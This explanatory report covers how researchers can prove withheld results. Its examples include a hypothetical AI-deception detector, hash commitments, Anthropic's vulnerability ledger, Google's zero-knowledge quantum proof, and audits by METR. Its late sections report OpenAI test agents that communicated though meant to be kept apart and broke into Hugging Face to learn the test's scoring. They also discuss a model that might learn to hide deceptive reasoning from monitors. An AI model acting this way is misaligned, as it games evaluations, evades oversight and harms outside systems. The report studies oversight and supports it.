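> In January 2027 we tested version 1.0 of our detector. It flagged 95 of 100 deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 6 of 300 honest ones. Given the sample sizes, the detection rate on similar answers could plausibly be about 89% to 98%, and the false alarm rate about 1% to 4%. The answers came from several chatbots, but 40 of the deceptive ones came from a single chatbot. We chose the prompts, so the results do not show how often chatbots lie or how well the detector works in ordinary conversations. Two of us labelled the answers before we ran the detector, and nobody outside the team has checked the labels or the results. Today we are publishing every label and flag, our labelling rules, the detector's threshold, the versions of all the chatbots but one, and 40 sample answers with their prompts. We are withholding the other answers because we still use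 them for testing, and the detector's design because we plan to patent it. We will publish both by 16 August 2027, except for passages that identify real users. If we do not publish the answers by then, we will withdraw the detection and false alarm rates. We expect to name the remaining chatbot on 3 May, after its developer has had time to respond.

"95% accurate" is wrong even on the team's own figures. The detector classified 389 of the 400 answers correctly, which is an accuracy of 97%, and that number depends on the team's choice to use three honest answers for every deceptive one. The counts avoid this problem, and readers can decide whether six false alarms in 300 honest answers is "almost none" for their purposes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance in a small sample but not for incorrect labels.

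The phrase "today's leading chatbots" suggests that the detector works equally well on all of them. The second version discloses that one chatbot supplied 40% of the deceptive answers, so the result may reflect that model more than the others. It also warns readers that the team selected the prompts, whereas Workado's customers could not have guessed that the 98.3% was based on academic text.

Suppose the "independent experts" were two colleagues who found the results plausible. They hadn't examined the labels or run the detector, so they didn't confirm the results. If an outsider later checks the answers, the team can add to the announcement that person's name, what they examined and any payment they received.

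The team removes the sentence about deploying trustworthy AI because it tested a detector, not what happens when a company relies on one. It also stops citing "safety reasons" for secrecy, since it is withholding most of the material to reuse a test set and obtain a patent. It replaces "soon" with a date and states what will happen if it misses that date.

The supportable version is much longer, and a journalist may quote only its first sentence. That sentence therefore includes both rates and the words "in our own test". The team can include the same qualification in its headline: "New detector flags 95 of 100 deceptive AI answers in its makers' own test".

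## Fixing and proving a result without revealing it

The invented team has promised to publish its remaining answers and its detector's design by 16 August 2027. It could change either in the six months before then, and readers would have no way to tell. In April, for example, the team might notice that ten of its "deceptive" answers were honest mistakes and quietly rewrite them, or it might improve the detector and release the better version as the one it tested in January.

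A hash commitment solves this problem with almost no effort. It is a short published fingerprint of a secret file, which can later be used to show that nobody has changed the file. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing cryptographically that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. With one, the team could show before August that its detector flags 95 of the 100 deceptive answers.

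### How the team seals its files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a long file from its fingerprint, or to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

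Suppose the team finishes labelling on 11 January 2027 and plans to run the detector the next day. Before the test, it takes these steps:

1. It saves each of the 400 answers as a separate file, with the prompt, the chatbot's name and version, and the label.
2. It saves the detector, the threshold and the analysis script (the program that counts the flags) as three more files.
3. It adds a different long random string to each of the 403 files and computes their fingerprints.
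4. It publishes the list of fingerprints and has an independent service record the date.
5. When it releases a file, it releases the random string too. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one published in January.

| Sealed item | What the team can no longer do unnoticed | When outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 answers | Rewrite an answer, swap it for another or change its label | 16 February for the 40 samples, by 16 August for most of the rest |
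| The detector | Release an improved version as the one it tested | By 16 August |
| The threshold | Move the cut-off after 11 January | 16 February |
| The analysis script | Change how it counts flags or drop awkward answers | 16 February |

The team seals each answer separately because it may never publish the passages that identify real users. If one fingerprint covered all 400 answers, withholding a single private medical detail would prevent the public from checking any of them.

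The date has to come from someone outside the team, since the team could change a date on its own website. Timestamping services sign a file's fingerprint together with the time they received it, without ever seeing the file. Some also record the fingerprint in a public blockchain. The date in a code repository is weaker evidence because the user's own computer usually supplies it.

### The limits of a hash commitment

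Some files are short enough to guess. If the threshold is a number from 0 to 1 with two decimal places, there are only 101 possibilities, and anyone can compute each one's fingerprint and see which matches. The random string prevents this because a guesser would have to find the string too. Each file needs its own string, since otherwise opening one file would make the others easier to guess.

A matching fingerprint shows that a file is unchanged, but the labels in it may still be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a 96% detection rate using code with a flawed threshold calculation, and that code would still have matched its fingerprint.

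The timestamp doesn't show when the team ran its test, either. The files existed by 11 January, but the team could have run the detector in December, adjusted the threshold to suit the results, and then sealed everything. The team could rule this out by sealing the detector and threshold first, then collecting its test answers from a chatbot version released afterwards.

A team can also seal many versions and open only the one that did well. Suppose it builds 20 useless detectors and gives each a test that a useless detector passes 5% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If one passes, the team can open only that one, and its fingerprint will match.

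To prevent this, the team should number its commitments in public, state what each is for, and open all of them, including those for detectors it abandoned. The team could still have made other commitments in secret, because timestamping services don't normally publish how many files each customer has stamped. A commitment the team announced before its test is therefore much better evidence than one it first mentions alongside a good result.

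Finally, a commitment can't force anyone to open it, so the team still needs the deadlines in its release plan.

### Anthropic's first commitments, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. The software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic withheld most of the details. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged that this secrecy made some of its claims hard to verify. Anthropic published the fingerprints of 15 documents, each a report of a flaw or code demonstrating one, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

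Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a commitment proves nothing about what the files contain and that "they could be empty". Even if all 15 documents are sound, they would not prove there were thousands of flaws.

Critics wanted to know how many of the flaws were real and how much they mattered, which the fingerprints couldn't show. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complained that the 244-page technical report on the model gave no count of new flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. Ten days after the announcement, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) saw no flood of patches for critical flaws and concluded that there was no evidence for the claims. Ten days was too soon to judge, since patches often take months.

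Anthropic had some evidence on severity. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that they would have over a thousand more critical flaws if this rate held for the remaining findings.

### The ledger in November 2026

Anthropic opened a public dashboard in May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, passed on its first figures: by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had patches. The dashboard includes a ledger of fingerprints for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

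| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Candidates the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Findings reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Findings reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| All findings reported | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Reports that maintainers have acknowledged | 3,635 |
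| Findings patched | 629 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |

The 94.2% rate covers only the candidates the firms reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look severe, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without the outside check, and Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were checking every report before it went out, and promised to announce any change to this process in advance.

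Patches are better evidence than the fingerprints or the confirmation rate, because maintainers have little reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May. In April, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited an industry veteran who thought the real problem was fixing flaws rather than finding them, and these figures fit that view.

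We can also check the April estimate of critical flaws against the dashboard. Claude and the firms still gave the same severity rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But of the 302 that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170 (56%). Most of the overall agreement comes from flaws that both rated "high", so the 89% agreement was a poor basis for estimating the number of critical flaws. Anthropic explains that the firms tend to give lower ratings because they consider each project's own severity rules, which Claude can't see.

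### Checking an entry in the ledger

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to verify an entry. Once the embargo on a flaw ends, Anthropic publishes a page about it with a downloadable file. The reader computes the file's fingerprint using SHA-3-512, another standard hash function, and compares it with the one in the ledger. The file lists the project, the type and location of the flaw, the severity ratings, a description and the steps to reproduce it. It also contains a separate fingerprint of the code that demonstrates the flaw.

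Anthropic specifies the file's format exactly, including the order of the fields and the lack of spaces between them, because a single extra space would change the fingerprint. The invented team should do the same, but it should add a random string to Anthropic's list of fields, which doesn't include one. A long technical description is hard to guess word for word even without a random string, but a file containing only a threshold would be easy to guess.

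Anthropic adds details to each entry as the case proceeds. Until Anthropic contacts the maintainer, the public sees only the fingerprint and a date, which is even less than Project Zero gives in its early notices. After reporting the flaw, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the embargo ends, it names the project and the type of flaw.

The dates are the weakest part of the system. Anthropic originally described each fingerprint as proof that a finding existed and of when it was committed. It now states that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. An entry dated 1 June may therefore have first appeared in August. With each dated edition, Anthropic publishes a checksum, which is a fingerprint of the dashboard's underlying data. Outsiders who save copies can show that an entry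 existed by a certain edition, but they can't confirm an earlier date.

Anthropic handles corrections better. It never removes a fingerprint from the ledger. If it withdraws a finding or discovers that two entries describe the same flaw, it marks the entry instead. Editing a finding's details creates a new fingerprint and a new entry, so the 7,349 entries don't represent 7,349 different flaws. In November, Anthropic found that many of its findings duplicated each other, so it lowered three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported, and explained the change on the dashboard.

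A permanent list lets outsiders look for problems. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined the ledger about five months into the project. It counted 202 fixed findings, while the dashboard's headline figure was 421, and it found more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. It therefore questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because a duplicate can still be a real flaw, but duplicates do show that a count of findings can exaggerate the number of separate flaws. In an earlier check, VulnCheck had found that some patches were older than Anthropic's reports, so Anthropic could not have prompted them.

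### Google's withheld quantum circuits

Outsiders can check a commitment only after its owner reveals the data, but a zero-knowledge proof lets them check a statement while the data stay secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a simple example. Someone feeds two secret numbers, 2 and 3, into a public program that adds them. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine runs the program and produces a proof that the result is 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

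Google used this method for a much larger calculation. On 31 March 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that Google's researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could do it in minutes. No such machine exists yet, but earlier estimates had required about 20 times as many qubits.

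Google's quantum researchers had always published the circuits (the full sequence of operations) behind their resource estimates. But in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published only the estimates, because they feared that hostile groups could use a detailed design. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography will also take much longer than patching a program, and security researchers already allow longer embargoes for flaws that are hard to fix.

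Babbush and colleagues also had good reasons not to stay silent. If cryptocurrency developers think an attack would need a far larger machine than it does, they may replace their cryptography too late. But a frightening estimate without evidence could also do damage, because a currency's value depends on public confidence. They needed to give a credible warning without providing instructions for an attack, and a zero-knowledge proof seemed to make that possible.

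### What Google proved

The most resource-intensive part of the attack is a calculation called point addition, which the full attack performs 28 times. Google proved that it had two circuits for this calculation. One uses at most 1,175 logical qubits (each made of many physical qubits to correct errors) and 2.7 million demanding operations, mostly of a kind called Toffoli gates. The other uses at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million of these operations. Each circuit gave the correct result on all 9,024 test inputs.

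The test program generated the inputs from a hash of the secret circuit. Any change to the circuit would have produced new inputs, so Google couldn't pick easy inputs and then design a circuit to suit them.

The test used 9,024 inputs because Google could have tried many circuits in private. With only 300 inputs, a circuit that is wrong 1% of the time would still pass about 5% of the time. Someone could keep making trivial changes to such a circuit, getting a new set of inputs each time, until one version passed. This is the same trick as with the 20 useless detectors. With 9,024 inputs, the chance of passing falls to about 1 in 2<sup>130</sup>, a number with 40 digits, which is too small a chance for repeated tries to help. A circuit that is right at least 99% of the time is good enough for the attack, which would then fail at most 1% of the time.

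Google's proof doesn't cover the whole attack. To get the total number of operations, Babbush and colleagues added about 200,000 to each point addition for looking up stored values, then multiplied by 28. For the second circuit this gives about 64 million operations, which is within their published limit of 70 million. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, an assessment by the cryptography company Symbolic Software, calls this step reasonable but points out that the proof would not catch a mistake in it. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has yet built at that scale.

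Symbolic Software also objected that outsiders could verify only the statement Google had chosen, and couldn't study the circuit, improve it or look for mistakes in the reasoning around it. The company considered the result strong but not conclusive evidence. It still advised its clients to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography in new systems, because moving too late would be far worse for them than moving too early.

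Google also published the circuits' fingerprints, but changed them between two versions of the paper. The researchers first hashed the circuit as their program stored it in memory, then hashed the file itself for the second version. They explained that the circuits were identical and kept the old code available so anyone could check the old fingerprints. The invented team can avoid having to explain such a change by stating from the start exactly which file it hashes.

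### A forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits, the company that had reviewed the AMD flaws in 2018, published a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's. It was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, half as many total operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof, although no quantum computer could run the circuit.

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found two bugs in the program that tests the circuits. The first was that, to save computing time, the program didn't check that every operation code in the secret file was valid when reading it. Ryan inserted invalid codes that made the program perform Toffoli operations without counting them. His circuit actually used almost six million of these operations.

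The second bug let Ryan use an irreversible operation. Operations on a quantum computer generally have to be reversible, so a circuit can't simply erase a value it no longer needs. But the program didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits, so he could reset a qubit to zero by using it for all of them. This made the circuit much easier to design.

Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits stressed that its forgery didn't affect Google's scientific claims. The cryptography had worked as intended, correctly proving that a program accepted a secret file, but the program was faulty. People who rely on such a proof no longer have to trust the researchers' word, but they still have to trust the program, the software that translates it for the computer and the proof system.

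Ryan could find the bugs because Google had published the test program with clear instructions. If the invented team produces a zero-knowledge proof, it should publish the program that counts the flags and give outsiders time to attack it before anyone relies on the result.

### The match from France

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria released his own circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that they use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He published the design and the code. In simulation, the circuits gave correct results on 10,000 random inputs, but he did not test every gate because he saved time by replacing some standard arithmetic circuits with ordinary calculations.

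The comparison with Google can't be exact, because Google proved only upper limits and its circuits may use fewer resources. By September, public designs had clearly beaten those limits. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes an open circuit that needs 49 fewer qubits and about 45% fewer resource-intensive operations than the limits for Google's second circuit.

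Craig Gidney, who had found Google's original improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explained that he had planned to publish the circuits until others questioned whether that was wise. The proofs were a compromise, and the team didn't expect the circuits to stay secret through the year. Four months before the announcement, the team had published the main idea, a way to multiply numbers with fewer qubits, in a paper on a different problem. Schrottenloher had read their earlier work and combined the ideas.

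Gidney now thinks the approach was a mistake and has concluded that "we should just publish openly." He gives three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the publicity could multiply the number of people working on it many times over. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Finally, the proof identifies who holds the secret, so criminals or governments know whom to threaten.

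His first two reasons apply to any result that others can work out for themselves. The episode shows that the secret was unlikely to last until the world had replaced its cryptography, which could take years. Google had also not announced a date for releasing the circuits. The episode doesn't show that Google was wrong to worry about misuse, since nobody could have used the circuits in those two months. Trail of Bits made the related point that a proof can persuade people that a fix is urgent but doesn't give defenders the technical details they would eventually get from ordinary disclosure.

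Schrottenloher's work was more useful to outsiders than Google's proof because it let them read the design. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) described the result as having moved from "claimed but unverifiable" to "confirmed and reproducible". "Unverifiable" is a little unfair to Google, since its proof did allow people to verify the central claim.

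The invented team's secret is safer, because nobody can work out the 400 test answers from the fact that they exist.

### A zero-knowledge proof for the invented detector

Suppose the team wants to prove its result on 16 February without releasing the answers or the detector. It has already published their fingerprints. The statement it would prove is this:

> We have the detector, the threshold and the 400 labelled answers that match these fingerprints. At this threshold, the detector flags 95 of the 100 answers labelled deceptive and 6 of the 300 labelled honest.

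A valid proof would rule out invented or miscounted results. It would leave most of the other doubts about the detector where they were.

| Question | Could a zero-knowledge proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the sealed detector produce the announced counts on the sealed answers? | Yes |
| Does any test answer appear word for word in a sealed set of training examples? | Yes, but the team may have trained the detector on other data too |
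| Are the labels correct? | No |
| Did the answers come from the chatbots the team names? | Not without a record that the chatbots' developers have signed |
| Do the answers resemble those in ordinary conversations? | No |

Google's case was easier because a program can calculate the correct result of point addition, so the test needed no human labels. The program could also draw its inputs at random from all the points on the curve. No program can calculate whether an answer is deceptive, and there is no complete list of chatbot answers from which to draw a fair sample. The team chose and labelled the answers, and a proof would not show that the sample was fair or that the labels were correct.

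A detector that is useless on new answers could still pass. The team could write a program that contains a list of the 95 deceptive answers and flags only those. It would score 95 out of 100 with no false alarms, and the proof would be valid. Google avoided this problem by generating the test inputs only after the circuit was fixed. For the detector, someone outside the team would have to supply new answers after the team had sealed it.

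How much computation a proof takes depends on the type of detector. An activation probe mostly multiplies a model's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 of these numbers per token in each layer, so for a model that size, scoring 400 answers of 200 tokens would take about 650 million multiplications. Google's proof covered a calculation of several billion steps, so a proof for the probe alone looks feasible. But it would start from activations that the team supplied. To prove that they came from the named model, the team would also have to prove the model's own calculations, which are vastly larger.

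In 2024, South and colleagues described a way to prove that a model with secret weights reaches a stated accuracy on public test data. The same year, Sun and colleagues reported that they could generate a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proofs for 400 answers would take about 100 hours, which is practical for a single announcement but not for every conversation a detector monitors. Each proof would take more work for Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than five times as large, and for a detector that writes out its reasoning before giving a rating. Newer proof systems may well be faster.

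These methods usually replace a model's decimal numbers with whole numbers, which can slightly change its scores. An answer close to the threshold might then get a different flag, so the team should check that the version used in the proof gives the same 400 flags as the version it tested.

This is probably too much trouble for a team that will publish everything in August. Making the fingerprints takes an afternoon, and an outside expert could check the counts in confidence faster than the team could build the proof. A proof would be more useful if the team kept the detector's design as a trade secret and sold access to the detector. Customers could then ask for proof that the flags on a sample of their own answers came from the detector the team sealed in January.

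## Letting outside reviewers check the evidence in confidence

In a controlled review, named outsiders inspect withheld evidence under a confidentiality agreement and then publish a statement about it. Human reviewers can judge whether an answer labelled "deceptive" really is deceptive, which no cryptographic proof can establish. Kaminsky's telephone briefings in 2008 and the paid check of CTS Labs' AMD flaws were rough versions of such a review. The outside firms that check Anthropic's vulnerability findings do similar work on a larger scale.

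The value of a review depends on terms that readers seldom see. They can't tell from "independent experts reviewed the data" whether the experts spent an hour or a month on it, or whether the team could have stopped them from publishing unfavorable findings.

### How a controlled review works

The team starts by finding reviewers who know the subject and have no stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for reviews of the largest AI developers, and most of these rules also suit a small team. The lead reviewer should own no shares in the company, and no reviewer's fee should depend on the findings. Reviewers should disclose their other financial ties, and anyone who recently worked for the company should have at most a narrow technical role. It also helps to include someone who doubts the result, as Kaminsky did.

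Before the reviewers see anything, they and the team sign an agreement on what the reviewers may examine and for how long, what they must keep secret, and what they may publish. The team needs to be able to remove secret material, such as a user's medical details, from the reviewers' public statement, but it shouldn't be able to change the conclusions or block publication. Once the agreement is signed, the team should announce the reviewers' names and the date their statement is due, so that people will notice if it never appears.

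The reviewers write down their questions, and what would count as a pass, before they look at any results. They choose their own tests rather than just repeating the team's. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say reviewers should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The team then reads a draft and corrects factual errors. If the reviewers reject an objection from the team, they print it with their answer.

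In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) makes maximum transparency the default and asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. For a controlled review, meeting that standard requires at least five things.

| What the statement must say | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | "The data" could mean all 400 answers or a two-page summary of them |
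| What they reran | Reproducing a result is a stronger check than reading about it |
| What the team refused or could not provide | A serious problem may lie in the part nobody saw |
| Who paid, and how much | Reviewers may go easy on a client they hope to keep |
| Who could edit the text, and what they changed | Silence about a problem means little if the team could delete the mention of it |

Reviewers should also say whether the secrecy is justified. The Oxford proposal for NeurIPS, by Vishwarupe and colleagues, would let the confidential panel rule that material isn't sensitive enough for private review. The submitting authors would then have to publish it.

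### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims much as accountants check financial statements. They define four AI Assurance Levels because a three-week test should inspire less confidence than a permanent inspection. Auditors at each level also get the access listed for the levels below it.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors get | What they could catch | What they could miss |
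|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the system through a programming interface; the model's written reasoning; the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
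| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from all the company's computers; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

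The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They recommended level 1 for every developer of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 needed years of research or heavy investment.

At the two lower levels, auditors may find mistakes but probably not fraud, because they take much of what the company tells them on trust. A company accused of faking its results therefore can't clear itself with a level 1 audit.

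The levels are preliminary and based on practice in other industries, so the last two columns are mostly forecasts. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They know the work well, but they also stand to benefit from more of it.

A small team with a detector doesn't need a $300,000 audit, but selective reporting first appears in the table at level 2, where auditors can see logs and interview staff. Reviewers who receive only a finished test set can't easily tell what the team left out of it.

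Reviewers can also address the wrong question. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews. A company with a weak framework could easily pass such a review. In the same way, reviewers might confirm that the invented team followed its labelling rules even if those rules count honest mistakes as lies, so they should say in their statement whether they also judged the rules.

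### Keeping both sides' secrets

Reviewers may have secrets too, such as private test questions that a developer could train its model on. In 2025 Bucknall, Trager and Osborne called the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy" and argued that existing arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly.

Most of the usual precautions protect the company. Reviewers work on its premises or on devices it monitors, and they face penalties if they leak anything. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies protect reviewers in turn by promising not to view, keep or train on the test questions. Reviewers can also plant distinctive text among the questions and later check whether a model has learned it.

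A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, could protect both the company and the reviewers. The company puts in its model, the reviewers put in their questions, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried software for this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that the public doesn't use. A laptop with no internet connection would be enough for reviewing the 400 answers.

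### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic cut some details from the public version and asked METR to review the full one.

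METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that lasted about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR received the uncut report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and answers to its questions, both in writing and on calls. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about deception or similar behaviour. A model trained that way might learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, where monitors look for them.

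Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible training pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have prompted this correction. METR prompted it by asking a good question, but relied on Anthropic to search honestly for the answer rather than finding the error in data it held.

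METR agreed that the risk was very low. It listed three significant objections and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Its main objection was that the model might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down, so that Anthropic's tests would miss it. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and this one's limited abilities.

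Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions fairly small and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The redacted material included details of how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR accepted that publishing this material could help competitors or people planning misuse.

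Only two kinds of hidden information mattered to METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing went into Claude Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, the public report now says that Anthropic shared both with METR. Readers don't know what the hidden passages contain, but they know which ones the argument depends on and that an outsider has read them.

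METR acknowledged that it couldn't verify the computing estimate or publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, to check whether their accounts agreed, but it managed only one interview. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency, but it is little protection against a misleading answer. Anthropic read the review before publication under a confidentiality agreement, and its reading led to no changes. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at level 1, which seems right given how much METR had to take on trust.

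METR's later reviews include practices worth copying. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one for each draft of the report, and explained the differences. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR saw five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Counts like these take one line and show a review's depth much better than the word "extensive" would.

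### METR's investigation at OpenAI, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the evidence. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own findings the same day. METR hadn't seen those findings in advance and didn't vouch for them.

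The two sides had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

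At first OpenAI gave METR only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied a much broader set. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. From this it estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Reviewers who suspect that a team has given them a flattering selection can use the same check if another record of the full collection exists.

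The investigators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. The transcripts were very long, and there were over a thousand of them, too many to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other 5%. METR reports that the analysis agents made errors it didn't notice for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

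The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months.

METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information other than a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

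METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it means readers should put more weight on the findings than on the report's praise for OpenAI's openness.

### Problems with confidential reviews

METR's worry shows that refusing a fee doesn't make a reviewer independent, because the reviewer still needs the company's permission to come back. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund for outside assessments, with the first money coming from founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. Reviewers would then depend on the industry for their income rather than on the company under review, but they would still need each company to give them access. A company would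 find it harder to refuse access if governments or insurers required an audit before buying or insuring its products, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

Qualified reviewers are scarce, and many AI experts own shares in the companies that need reviewing. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors, training academics to join them and combining specialists from several organisations. These steps will take time, and they address a shortage of people who can audit a whole AI company. Far more people can judge whether a chatbot's answer is a lie, so the shortage doesn't excuse the invented team from outside review.

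Each additional reviewer also increases the risk of a leak. Keeping the material on the company's premises reduces that risk but gives reviewers less time with it. This restriction is justified for dangerous material, but probably not for the 400 answers.

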